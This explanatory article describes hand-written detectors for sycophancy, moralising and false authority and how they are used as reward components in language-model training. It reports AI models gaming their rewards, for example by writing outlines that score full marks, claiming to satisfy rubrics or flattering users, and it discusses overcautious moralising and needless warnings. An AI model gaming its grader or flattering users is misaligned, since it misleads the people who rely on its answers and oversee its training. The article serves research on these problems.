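# Hand-written detectors of response flaws as reward components, and how training exploits them

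## Why a learned reward is supplemented with written rules

In language model training, a detector is a hand-written check for one specific flaw in an answer, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), moralising, or claiming authority the model does not have. A detector can be a few lines of code or a written criterion that a second language model, the grader, applies to the answer. When a detector flags an answer, the answer gets a lower reward, so training makes answers of that kind rarer.

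Detectors usually work alongside a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices which answers they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on human feedback as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned ones. Developers have since added hand-written parts back because learned scores also have faults.

### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus (pre-training) and then to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), after which it can hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from this model and treats it as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer given the prompt.

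Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give every answer a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a rater would pick. In the common Bradley–Terry version the prediction is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time.

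The policy then samples answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. No human needs to read the new answers, which makes the method cheap but also means that nobody may notice when the scores are wrong.

One safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model learned from pairs of answers that the starting model wrote, and that the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those.

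Much recent work runs the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so only reward differences within the group matter. GRPO normally includes a KL term, but developers can leave it out, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

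### How a reward comes to favour agreement

Raters do not always prefer the true answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide some of the earlier evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a regression to predict the rater's choice from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was one of the most predictive features. Each feature had a small effect, at most about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

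Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are probably close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model. But reinforcement learning does roughly the same thing when it searches for answers that a reward model scores highly.

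Their results are less clear on whether searching for high-scoring answers makes a policy more sycophantic overall. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways, giving warmer feedback on texts the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes more often. But picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model reduced the repetition of mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a condition that tells the two outcomes apart. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Each answer gets the label A = 1 if it endorses the belief and A = 0 if it corrects it. Training, in their idealised version, finds the policy π that maximises

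average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π_base is the policy before this stage and β stands for optimisation pressure. (Many papers use β for the price of drift instead, so that a large β means a more cautious update.) The problem has an exact solution: multiply the old probability of every answer by e^(β × reward), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

A one-point difference in reward can turn a minority response into the most common one. Suppose the base policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one. Endorsement then rises to 54% of answers at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2.

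Real rewards vary within both groups of answers, so the exact condition uses the average of e^(β × reward) in each group. Sycophancy on that prompt grows if and only if this average is larger for the endorsing answers than for the correcting ones. Under weak pressure, it is enough to compare ordinary mean rewards, so a little optimisation produces more agreement if agreement scores higher on average than correction. The size of the shift also depends on the base policy. If that policy corrects the belief practically every time, there are hardly any endorsing answers whose probability optimisation can multiply.

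Mean scores can mispredict which behaviour strong training will favour. Suppose 95% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 4, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. Correcting answers have the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.2, so very gentle training favours them. With stronger training, at β = 1, the few high-scoring endorsements outweigh all the other answers, and endorsement becomes more common.

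Raters' choices affect the reward gap between endorsing and correcting answers only when raters compare one kind with the other. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, the gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so the learned reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most pairs. For example, if raters choose the endorsing answer with probability 55% in nine pairs out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, and the learned reward favours correction.

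Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models for this gap. For each question with a planted error, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, agreement with the error rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on most of these questions and still encourage sycophancy during training on about a third of them.

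### How far preferences are to blame

Later measurements suggest that human raters are less to blame for sycophancy than they had seemed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they sided with the user. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in the third dataset. It was often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but it reached 23.4 points on mistaken moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena.

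Models may also be sycophantic before preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

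One of those families was OLMo 3, on which the results conflict. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer under pushback 12% of the time before its preference stage and 32% after it. Yang and colleagues, using their own pushback test, found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% at the same stage. Their rebuttals escalated in four steps, up to a citation, and perhaps overturned so many answers before the preference stage that the rate had less room to rise.

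Researchers disagree partly about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two behaviours in 13 open checkpoints. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Yang's and Blank's teams mostly studied direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so their findings bear only indirectly on the mechanism above.

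The origin of a flaw matters less to a reward designer than one might expect, because a habit that entered during supervised fine-tuning will survive reinforcement learning if the reward does not penalize it. Sharma and colleagues argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but the one used did not. Cleaning the preference data looks like a poor substitute for penalizing the flaw in the reward. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of caving in OLMo 3's preference data, and filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples had only a weak effect.

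### What a written rule adds

The obvious repair is to subtract something from the reward when an answer has the flaw. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this kind,

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

applied to prompts with a false belief. With the right λ, it changes the trained policy as little as possible while stopping agreement with such beliefs from growing. In practice A has to come from a detector, and λ is the detector's weight.

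Each detector flags a specific flaw, so a developer can check a flagged answer against the rule and decide whether the flag was fair. A reward model returns only one number, which doesn't identify the flaw. Sharma and colleagues needed thousands of annotated comparisons just to estimate how much credit raters gave to agreement. Rules are also easier to update. If a rule is wrong or the company changes what it wants, someone can rewrite a sentence, whereas preference data already collected can go out of date when the policy changes, as OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* points out.

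Written rules can still cause harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 well-meaning values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a rubric (a list of criteria for a grader) for each. They then trained a small model with GRPO on each rubric and on a counterpart that rewarded the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the original rubrics and 36.93% with the opposite ones, against 37.89% with a neutral grader. The effect was modest, but a developer could find and delete the line that caused it, since the social harmony rubric explicitly favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

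Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind, was an early system with written rules in its reward. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke the aims "helpful, correct and harmless" down into 23 short rules. One rule prohibited threats, and another prohibited claiming to have feelings or opinions. Paid participants each received a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then marked whether it had. The team trained a rule reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that a dialogue violates a given rule.

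Sparrow's total reward was the sum of the preference score, the mean of the rule scores, and programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. The first two were rescaled to a comparable range. A KL penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

Glaese and colleagues also trained versions with parts of this reward missing, and the results are perhaps the clearest argument for including rules. Raters liked the answers of the model trained on the preference reward alone far more than those of the untrained baseline, but that model broke more rules under probing. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did adding hostile questions to the training prompts, and doing both worked best. The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. It remained weak on several rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, for which the team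 had collected fewer labels.

In Sparrow, people wrote the rules, but a network trained on human labels decided whether an answer followed them. Later systems eliminated most of that labelling. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, in place since the launch of GPT-4, use a fixed language model to check answers against written statements during training. A text search is enough to detect a mechanical sign, such as a stock phrase of praise.

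In proposing their correction, Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement will make mistakes that training may exploit, because users often imply a belief without stating it and an answer can endorse that belief through selective framing. A written rule describes signs of a flaw, such as a compliment in the first line or an unearned "as an expert". Training rewards the policy for removing these signs, but the flaw may remain.

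## Defining sycophancy, moralising and false authority

A written criterion is useful only if two people who apply it to the same answer usually reach the same verdict. Everyday words like "sycophantic" and "preachy" are too loose for that. Most of the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe a sycophant as someone who flatters powerful people for personal gain, but a grader can't determine a motive from a chatbot's answer. A detector needs a definition based on things a grader can check, such as the words of the answer, the user's request and the facts.

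Shapira and colleagues, whose correction appeared in the previous section, define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as support for the user that displaces independent judgement, even without a factual error. Politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and fitting empathy do not count as sycophancy on their own. Both definitions still cover several behaviours, and a grader needs different information to recognise each one.

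### Praise

Opening praise is a compliment to the user before the answer begins, such as "What a brilliant question!" A grader can spot it from the response alone. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. By this definition, "I understand why you feel that way" is not praise, because it acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anyone. Simple word lists can misjudge praise, since "perfectly adequate" is faint approval and "terribly effective" is a strong compliment.

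It is harder to decide whether the user deserved the praise. "Great job working through the problem!" suits a five-year-old who has just done a sum, but it is excessive for an engineer. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a measure around this difference. They score the observed praise P by adding up the intensity of every praising sentence. They then estimate the warranted praise W from the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the quality expected of that user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

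W = α × σ(b₀ + b₁ × (V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises when users beat expectations but never passes α. With made-up constants α = 1, b₀ = −2 and b₁ = 5, a child's correct answer (V = 1, E = 0.2) warrants praise of 0.88, and an engineer's (V = 1, E = 0.95) warrants 0.15. A compliment of intensity 0.6 is then fine for the child and excessive by 0.45 for the engineer. The full measure calculates this excess separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and takes a weighted sum.

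The researchers labelled 1,000 responses themselves, fitted the constants to some of them, and tested the measure on the rest. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random excessive response above a random acceptable one. The amount of praise alone scored 0.851, and adding the user's contribution and expected ability raised this to 0.919. GPT-5.4, used as a grader and given the whole conversation, scored 0.700.

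So praise alone is a fairly good sign of excess. But the test conversations included benchmark scores and invented users whose ability the researchers had estimated, and real prompts rarely have either. People also disagree about where excess begins. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, agreed with each other at a Cohen's κ of 0.581 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and with the researchers at an average of 0.454.

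A developer can avoid the problem by banning all opening compliments. Some of the banned compliments will be deserved, but losing them seems to matter little when the user only wanted an answer. It matters more when a student asks whether an excellent proof is any good.

Such a ban would also miss much of the flattery. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning but in at most 2.8% on mathematics, chemistry or economics. In all four models that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured, most of the excessive praise was for what the user had produced. Often it described an ordinary remark as unusually insightful, which a model can do anywhere in an answer.

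### Agreement with a false belief

Agreement is easier to define exactly, at least where a question has a correct answer. In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) write c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y* for the truth. They call agreement (y = c) genuine if c = y* and sycophantic if c ≠ y*. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic if the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 but genuine if the user says 6, so a grader needs to know the correct answer.

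A model may also repeat a false claim because it does not know better. The researchers therefore count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion. Distinguishing deference from ignorance thus requires seeing the model's answer to the neutral version of the prompt as well. The distinction may not matter much for a reward, because the answer is wrong in both cases, but it matters for deciding whether a change in training has reduced sycophancy.

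Users can also imply a belief, as in Shapira and colleagues' example, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" An answer that lists the experts' supposed motives accepts the premise, even without the words "yes" or "you're right".

Praise and agreement can occur separately, since a model can compliment users while correcting them. The 2025 paper found a separate direction for each behaviour in the internal activations of several models. Pushing the activations along one direction changed that behaviour and left the others nearly unchanged. Training differs from this kind of steering, but the result is a reason to doubt that a penalty on compliments will also reduce agreement with false claims.

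Good and bad agreement are harder to separate in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, each on only the questions where it had scored the correct option highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. The team tried removing the activation direction linked to agreement, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. This seems to conflict with the clear separation in the 2025 paper. One possible reason is that Fein and colleagues worked on the last layer of reward models, whereas the earlier team studied models that write answers and found the sharpest separation in the middle layers.

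### Inflated feedback and validation of conduct

Feedback on a poem or business plan can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers detect inflated feedback by changing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the feedback changes with it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) followed a method from Sharma and colleagues. They asked a model for feedback on each poem three times, once with no stated opinion, once with "I really like the poem" added to the prompt, and once with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged which feedback was more positive.

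From these verdicts, Papadatos and Freedman calculated how often the feedback was more positive than the neutral version when the user liked the poem, and how often when the user disliked it. The two rates are similar for a model that ignores the user's opinion, and 100% and 0% for a completely sycophantic one. The gap between them grew when they used UltraRM, a public reward model, to pick the best of up to 32 answers.

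This comparison misses a model that gushes over every poem, whatever the user thinks of it, because such a model shows no gap. The excess-praise measure would catch it by comparing the praise with the quality of the work, but that requires someone to rate the work. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should show both independence and restraint. According to The Decoder, the February 2025 version called for models to act like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

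Validation of conduct means approving of what users have done or plan to do. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the ELEPHANT benchmark measures it as excessive validation of the user's desired self-image. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists other studies that measure it as endorsing the user's side in a personal conflict, or failing to push back on how the user frames a request for advice.

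This kind of sycophancy can do harm without any compliment or false statement. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

The model usually gets only one side of a quarrel. A useful check is to describe the same events from the other person's point of view and see whether the model then supports that person instead. If it supports whoever is speaking, its approval is not evidence of how that person behaved.

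Some validation is good practice. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) asked mental health clinicians about model replies to clients, and the clinicians disagreed. One thought that affirming the client helps and that the situation called for validation. Another objected that it "doesn't challenge thinking". Several said that it depends on timing, and that agreement should come before challenge. A sentence that fails in the twentieth message of a conversation could therefore have been right in the second, so a grader needs to see more than the last exchange to judge it.

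### Moralising

Moralising is unrequested moral judgement of the user or the request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and which it uses in training them, has similar wording. Its list of overcautious habits includes an answer that "lectures or moralizes about topics when the person hasn't asked for ethical guidance". The blog post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces the list.

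The list also includes related flaws that should have their own criteria: refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, assuming bad intent, adding needless warnings, and being condescending about people's ability to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a reason for such rules in its first general principle, which is that the company wants its models to be as helpful to users as possible and to leave them as much freedom as is safe and feasible.

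An answer moralises if it contains a moral judgement that the user did not ask for. The judgement is visible in the answer, but only the prompt shows whether the user asked for it. A grader who sees both can usually decide without looking up any facts.

Refusal is different from moralising. "I can't help with that" withholds help without judging anyone, while a complete and useful answer can still end in a lecture. A response that both refuses and moralises needs a separate verdict on each. Otherwise, a developer who penalises moralising may end up penalising justified refusals.

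A relevant safety warning gives users information they can act on, such as "Don't mix bleach with ammonia, because the gas is toxic." A sentence like "A responsible person would think twice about this" doesn't explain what might go wrong. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether deleting the sentence would make the user more likely to get hurt, unknowingly break a law or fail at the task.

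The same sentence can be ethical advice or moralising, depending on what the user asked. Suppose a father asks whether it was wrong to read his daughter's diary. "You broke her trust" answers his question, and a reply that avoided any judgement would be evasive. If he had asked only how to mend the diary's lock, the same sentence would be moralising.

Some moralising is hard to classify. Suppose a user wants help ending a friendship by text message, and the assistant says the friend will probably find a text hurtful. The user can act on that prediction, but it is also a mild reproach. A sensible rule would allow one brief warning and flag an answer that went on to discuss what friends owe each other. Moralising can also look harmless because it uses no moral vocabulary. For example, "I'll assume you have the owner's permission" raises a suspicion that the user may have given no reason for.

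The definitions of moralising and sycophancy need to be compatible. If failing to challenge a user's framing counts as sycophancy, and challenging it unasked counts as moralising, some prompts have no acceptable answer. One solution is to treat factual corrections as always acceptable, and judgements of conduct as acceptable only when the user wants them or somebody may come to harm.

### False authority

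An answer has false authority when it presents a stronger basis for belief than the model has. The crudest form is an invented credential or experience, such as "in my fifteen years as a nurse". A language model has had no career, so the phrase is false whenever the model speaks for itself. But the phrase is acceptable in a cover letter that a nurse has asked the model to draft, or in a fictional character's dialogue, so the grader needs to see the prompt to tell these cases apart.

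The phrase "studies show" with no study cited is harder to judge. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) warned that unverified attributions could be very convincing to users while doing little to guarantee accuracy. A text check can detect the phrase and the lack of a source, but not whether the studies exist. "Studies show that smoking causes lung cancer" is true and well supported even without a citation, whereas an answer may cite an author, a year and a journal that are all made up.

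The remaining form is expressing more certainty than the evidence supports. Researchers look for it with word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list that includes "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly", and ignores a match if a negation appears in the three preceding words, so "not clearly" does not count. Such a list finds confident language, but confidence is often justified, as in "The capital of Vanuatu is definitely Port Vila".

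False authority is also different from being wrong. "I think it's Luganville, but I'm not sure" is an honest error. "As a geographer, I can tell you it's Port Vila" is correct but has false authority. A detector that flags every wrong answer would duplicate a check for accuracy and miss the second case.

A single answer often can't show whether a model's certainty is justified, because a model that says "I'm certain" and is right may have guessed. A better test is how often the model is right when it sounds certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with prompts that invited expressions of confidence. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

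A model can sound certain without using confident words. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, together with the opening of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. People relied on openings like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and did the same for plain openings like "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A wrong answer stated plainly therefore misleads people about as much as an emphatic one, but a detector that searches for confident words won't flag it.

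### How reward models treat uncertainty

Learned rewards make this problem worse, because they tend to penalise doubt. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score the openings of answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening with that lead over a doubtful one would win more than 99% of comparisons.

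That reward model penalised expressions of doubt strongly, but the human raters whose choices it was trained on disfavoured them only slightly. Such expressions appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The raters did not favour emphatic certainty.

Fein and colleagues show that newer reward models have the same bias. They argue that a reward model able to answer a question should rank the possible answers like this:

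correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

To test this, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last step. The models' accuracy at picking correct answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used, but the other four were newer and close to the best available.

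The team also attached labels of low, medium and high confidence to each correct answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether the model preferred high confidence mainly on the questions where it had picked the correct answer. The correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.35, so the preference for confident labels was only weakly related to the model's accuracy.

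A penalty on "definitely" and "undoubtedly" pushes the policy towards plain statements, which the OpenAssistant model already scored highest and which people trusted as much as emphatic ones. The policy would drop those words but still present wrong answers as certain. To counter the bias, a detector has to score a wrong answer lower without a hedge than with one, which requires identifying the wrong answers.

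Hedging can also be a flaw, so rewarding it everywhere is no solution. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to caption images, uses a hand-written penalty that counts words such as "possibly" and "appears" and lowers the reward once a caption exceeds an allowance that grows with its length. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes genuine expressions of doubt from performed hesitancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* included hedging in its preliminary list of facets of sycophancy, presumably because a vague answer is a way to avoid contradicting someone. The word "perhaps" alone doesn't show whether a response is appropriately marking an uncertain claim or avoiding a clear one.

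### Signs and flaws side by side

For each flaw, the table lists a sign that a text check could find, a sound answer that has the sign, and a flawed answer that lacks it.

| Flaw | Visible sign | Sound answer with the same sign | Flawed answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved praise | A compliment in the first line | "Great job!" to a child who has just solved a hard sum | A plain opening, then a later remark that a routine idea is unusually profound |
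| Agreement with a false belief | "Yes, you're right" | The same words when the user is right | A list of reasons why experts "lie", with no correction of the premise |
| Inflated feedback | Warm words about the user's work | A warm review of a strong poem, equally warm if the user dislikes it | A measured review that leaves out a serious fault because the user loves the story |
| Validation of conduct | "You did the right thing" | The same words to someone who reported a dangerous fault at work | Help with an angry message that treats one side of a quarrel as settled fact |
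| Moralising | "You should", "it would be wrong to" | Ethical advice that the user asked for | "I'll assume you have permission", when nothing suggested otherwise |
| Invented credentials or experience | "In my years as a nurse" | A cover letter drafted for a nurse | "We see this on the ward all the time" |
| Attribution without a source | "Studies show", with no study named | A true summary of well-established research | A complete citation of a paper that does not exist |
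| Certainty beyond the evidence | "Definitely", "undoubtedly" | "The capital of Vanuatu is definitely Port Vila" | "It's Luganville" |

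## Building a detector and measuring its errors

Developers build detectors in four main ways. Code can search an answer for set phrases, count something in it, or examine one part of it, such as the first sentence. The fourth way is to have a grader apply a written criterion. Code costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result on the same text, but it only finds visible signs of a flaw. A grader can judge meaning, but it costs more and its errors are harder to predict.

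### Phrase lists and regular expressions

A phrase list is a set of strings that the code looks for in an answer. A regular expression is a pattern that covers several strings at once. For example, the pattern

`(great|good|excellent) question`

finds "Great question!" and "That's an excellent question" if the search ignores capitals. It also finds "Here are some good questions to ask your landlord", which is a false positive. It doesn't find "What a perceptive question", which is a false negative. Adding "perceptive" to the pattern fixes that one case.

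Phrase lists are the most transparent kind of detector, because the code can print the matching words to show why it flagged an answer. Their errors are usually just as easy to explain. A search matches phrases the model is quoting as well as its own words, and it finds nothing in languages the list doesn't cover.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* suggests a system prompt for Llama 4 that bans phrases that "imply moral superiority or a sense of authority", including "it's important to", "it's unethical to" and "Remember…". This is an instruction to the model, not part of a reward, but a developer could search for the same phrases during training to detect moralising. The search would wrongly flag useful advice such as "It's important to switch off the power before you touch the wires" and miss reproaches such as "A decent person would have called first".

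Such lists can be more useful for choosing which answers to check more closely. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of how to prepare small models for training on rubrics, used phrase matching to find answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. It flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers from late in one training run. A grader told to give no credit for such claims alone then rescored the flagged answers, and the mean score of the whole set fell from 0.83 to 0.40. The flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 each, where 1 is full marks. Many of them probably did have a real problem, but the drop doesn't show how many flags were wrong. It also doesn't show how many bad answers the search missed, because the unflagged answers kept their old scores.

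### Counts and ratios

Some flaws depend on quantity. One "possibly" in an image caption is harmless, but a dozen make the caption useless. A detector that counts such words therefore needs a threshold, and dividing the count by the number of words in the answer also accounts for its length.

In another run, *OPD Before RL* describes a policy that had begun to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs". The grader gave this response 30 out of 30. To find similar responses, the researchers flagged any with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, the rule flagged 42.6% of responses.

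This rule can also flag valid procedural advice. Someone who asks how to structure a job interview may want exactly five bullet points of that kind. The rule also passes an empty outline with four bullets. The threshold of five is visible in the code, but it is a judgement, and a developer would need to check a sample of sound answers to see how often they reach it.

Ratios have a different weakness in that padding lowers them. If an answer with three compliments grows from 100 words to 200, their density halves, but the user still reads all three.

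### Checks on one part of an answer

Some flaws usually appear in the same part of a response. Compliments to the user tend to come first, and lectures often come last. Searching only that part removes many false positives, such as when a compliment detector matches "good questions for the landlord" in the middle of a list.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its language model of that name, includes a rule that responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question. Moonshot had a language model apply the rule, but code could approximate it by searching for compliments before the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.

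Limiting the search to the first sentence also causes errors. In "Hi! What a great question", the first sentence is "Hi!", so the search never reaches the compliment. Simple code also treats the full stop in "Dr." as the end of a sentence. Searching the first 200 characters avoids both problems but brings back some of the false positives.

### Written criteria applied by a grader

Many systems combine code with a language model grader. *Kimi K2* used code to check whether responses followed instructions with a measurable result, such as a length limit, and a language model for instructions that need judgement. It also checked for responses in which the model falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

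A criterion works best when the grader has all the information needed to apply it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends writing each item so that a human or a model can assess it on its own, without outside context or specialist knowledge. A rule against opening compliments meets this standard, but a rule against agreeing with false beliefs meets it only if someone writes the correct answer into the criterion.

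The grader also needs to know what "true" means for a flaw. For an ordinary criterion, "true" means that the answer did something right, but for a flaw it means that the answer has the flaw. The grader prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore includes the instruction "return true when that behavior is present." Double negatives make mistakes more likely. For example, one criterion from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, deducts five points if the answer "does not advise on seeking professional help" when symptoms get worse, so the grader has to return "true" when that advice is missing.

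Detailed grading instructions can separate flaws that look alike. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, instructs its grader to tag an unrequested "good instinct" as inflated praise. A biased verdict gets a different tag if the user asked for a verdict on their own choice and the first reply gave it. A verdict that appears only after the user pushes back gets a third. The grader scores the conversation before tagging it and can't change the score later, so finding more kinds of sycophancy doesn't make the score worse.

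A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a grader scale from −10 to +10, with the highest score for an answer that agrees with, validates or adopts the user's premise. The wording doesn't mention whether the premise is true, so an answer that agreed with a user that the Earth is round would score as fully sycophantic. The scale therefore only suits prompts whose premises the model should reject.

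Cost limits how good a grader developers can use. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman paid about $0.04 each time GPT-4 compared two pieces of feedback, and one experiment cost $300. Reinforcement learning needs far more grading. The training runs in *OPD Before RL* used batches of 512 prompts with eight answers each, or 4,096 answers per step. At $0.04 an answer, grading 600 steps would cost about $98,000. The researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open model, as the grader, partly for speed. They accepted that a more capable grader might have given more reliable rewards.

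A grader is also less transparent than code, especially if its prompt forbids explanations to save time. One remedy is to require a quotation for every verdict. *OPD Before RL* rescored the flagged answers with a grader that had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. It then removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

This last step lowered the mean score only from 0.42 to 0.40. Almost all of the earlier fall came from the new instructions, with the same model grading the same answers. A grader's error rate therefore depends on its prompt as well as on the model, and a developer who rewrites the prompt has to measure the error rate again.

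Graders can be inconsistent too. When Papadatos and Freedman swapped the order of two pieces of feedback, GPT-4's verdict on which was more positive changed 17.5% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure to 27.5%, though they tested this on only 20 poems. So they asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the verdicts. A small sentiment-analysis model was not a good substitute. It rated "It's good, however it has flaws" very slightly more positive than "It's good".

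Penalising one flaw can encourage another. The rules in *Kimi K2* penalise self-assessment, including hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the team warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. A rule against self-praise could therefore produce more wrong answers that sound plain and direct, and people tend to trust such answers.

Most rubrics contain few criteria for flaws. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analysed rewarded an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% penalised unwanted content or required the grader to verify that the answer was correct. Some criteria that reward content ask for disclaimers, and a model can satisfy those by adding standard warnings. If a developer adds a detector for needless warnings, other criteria in the rubric may still reward the same sentences.

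### Probes on internal activations

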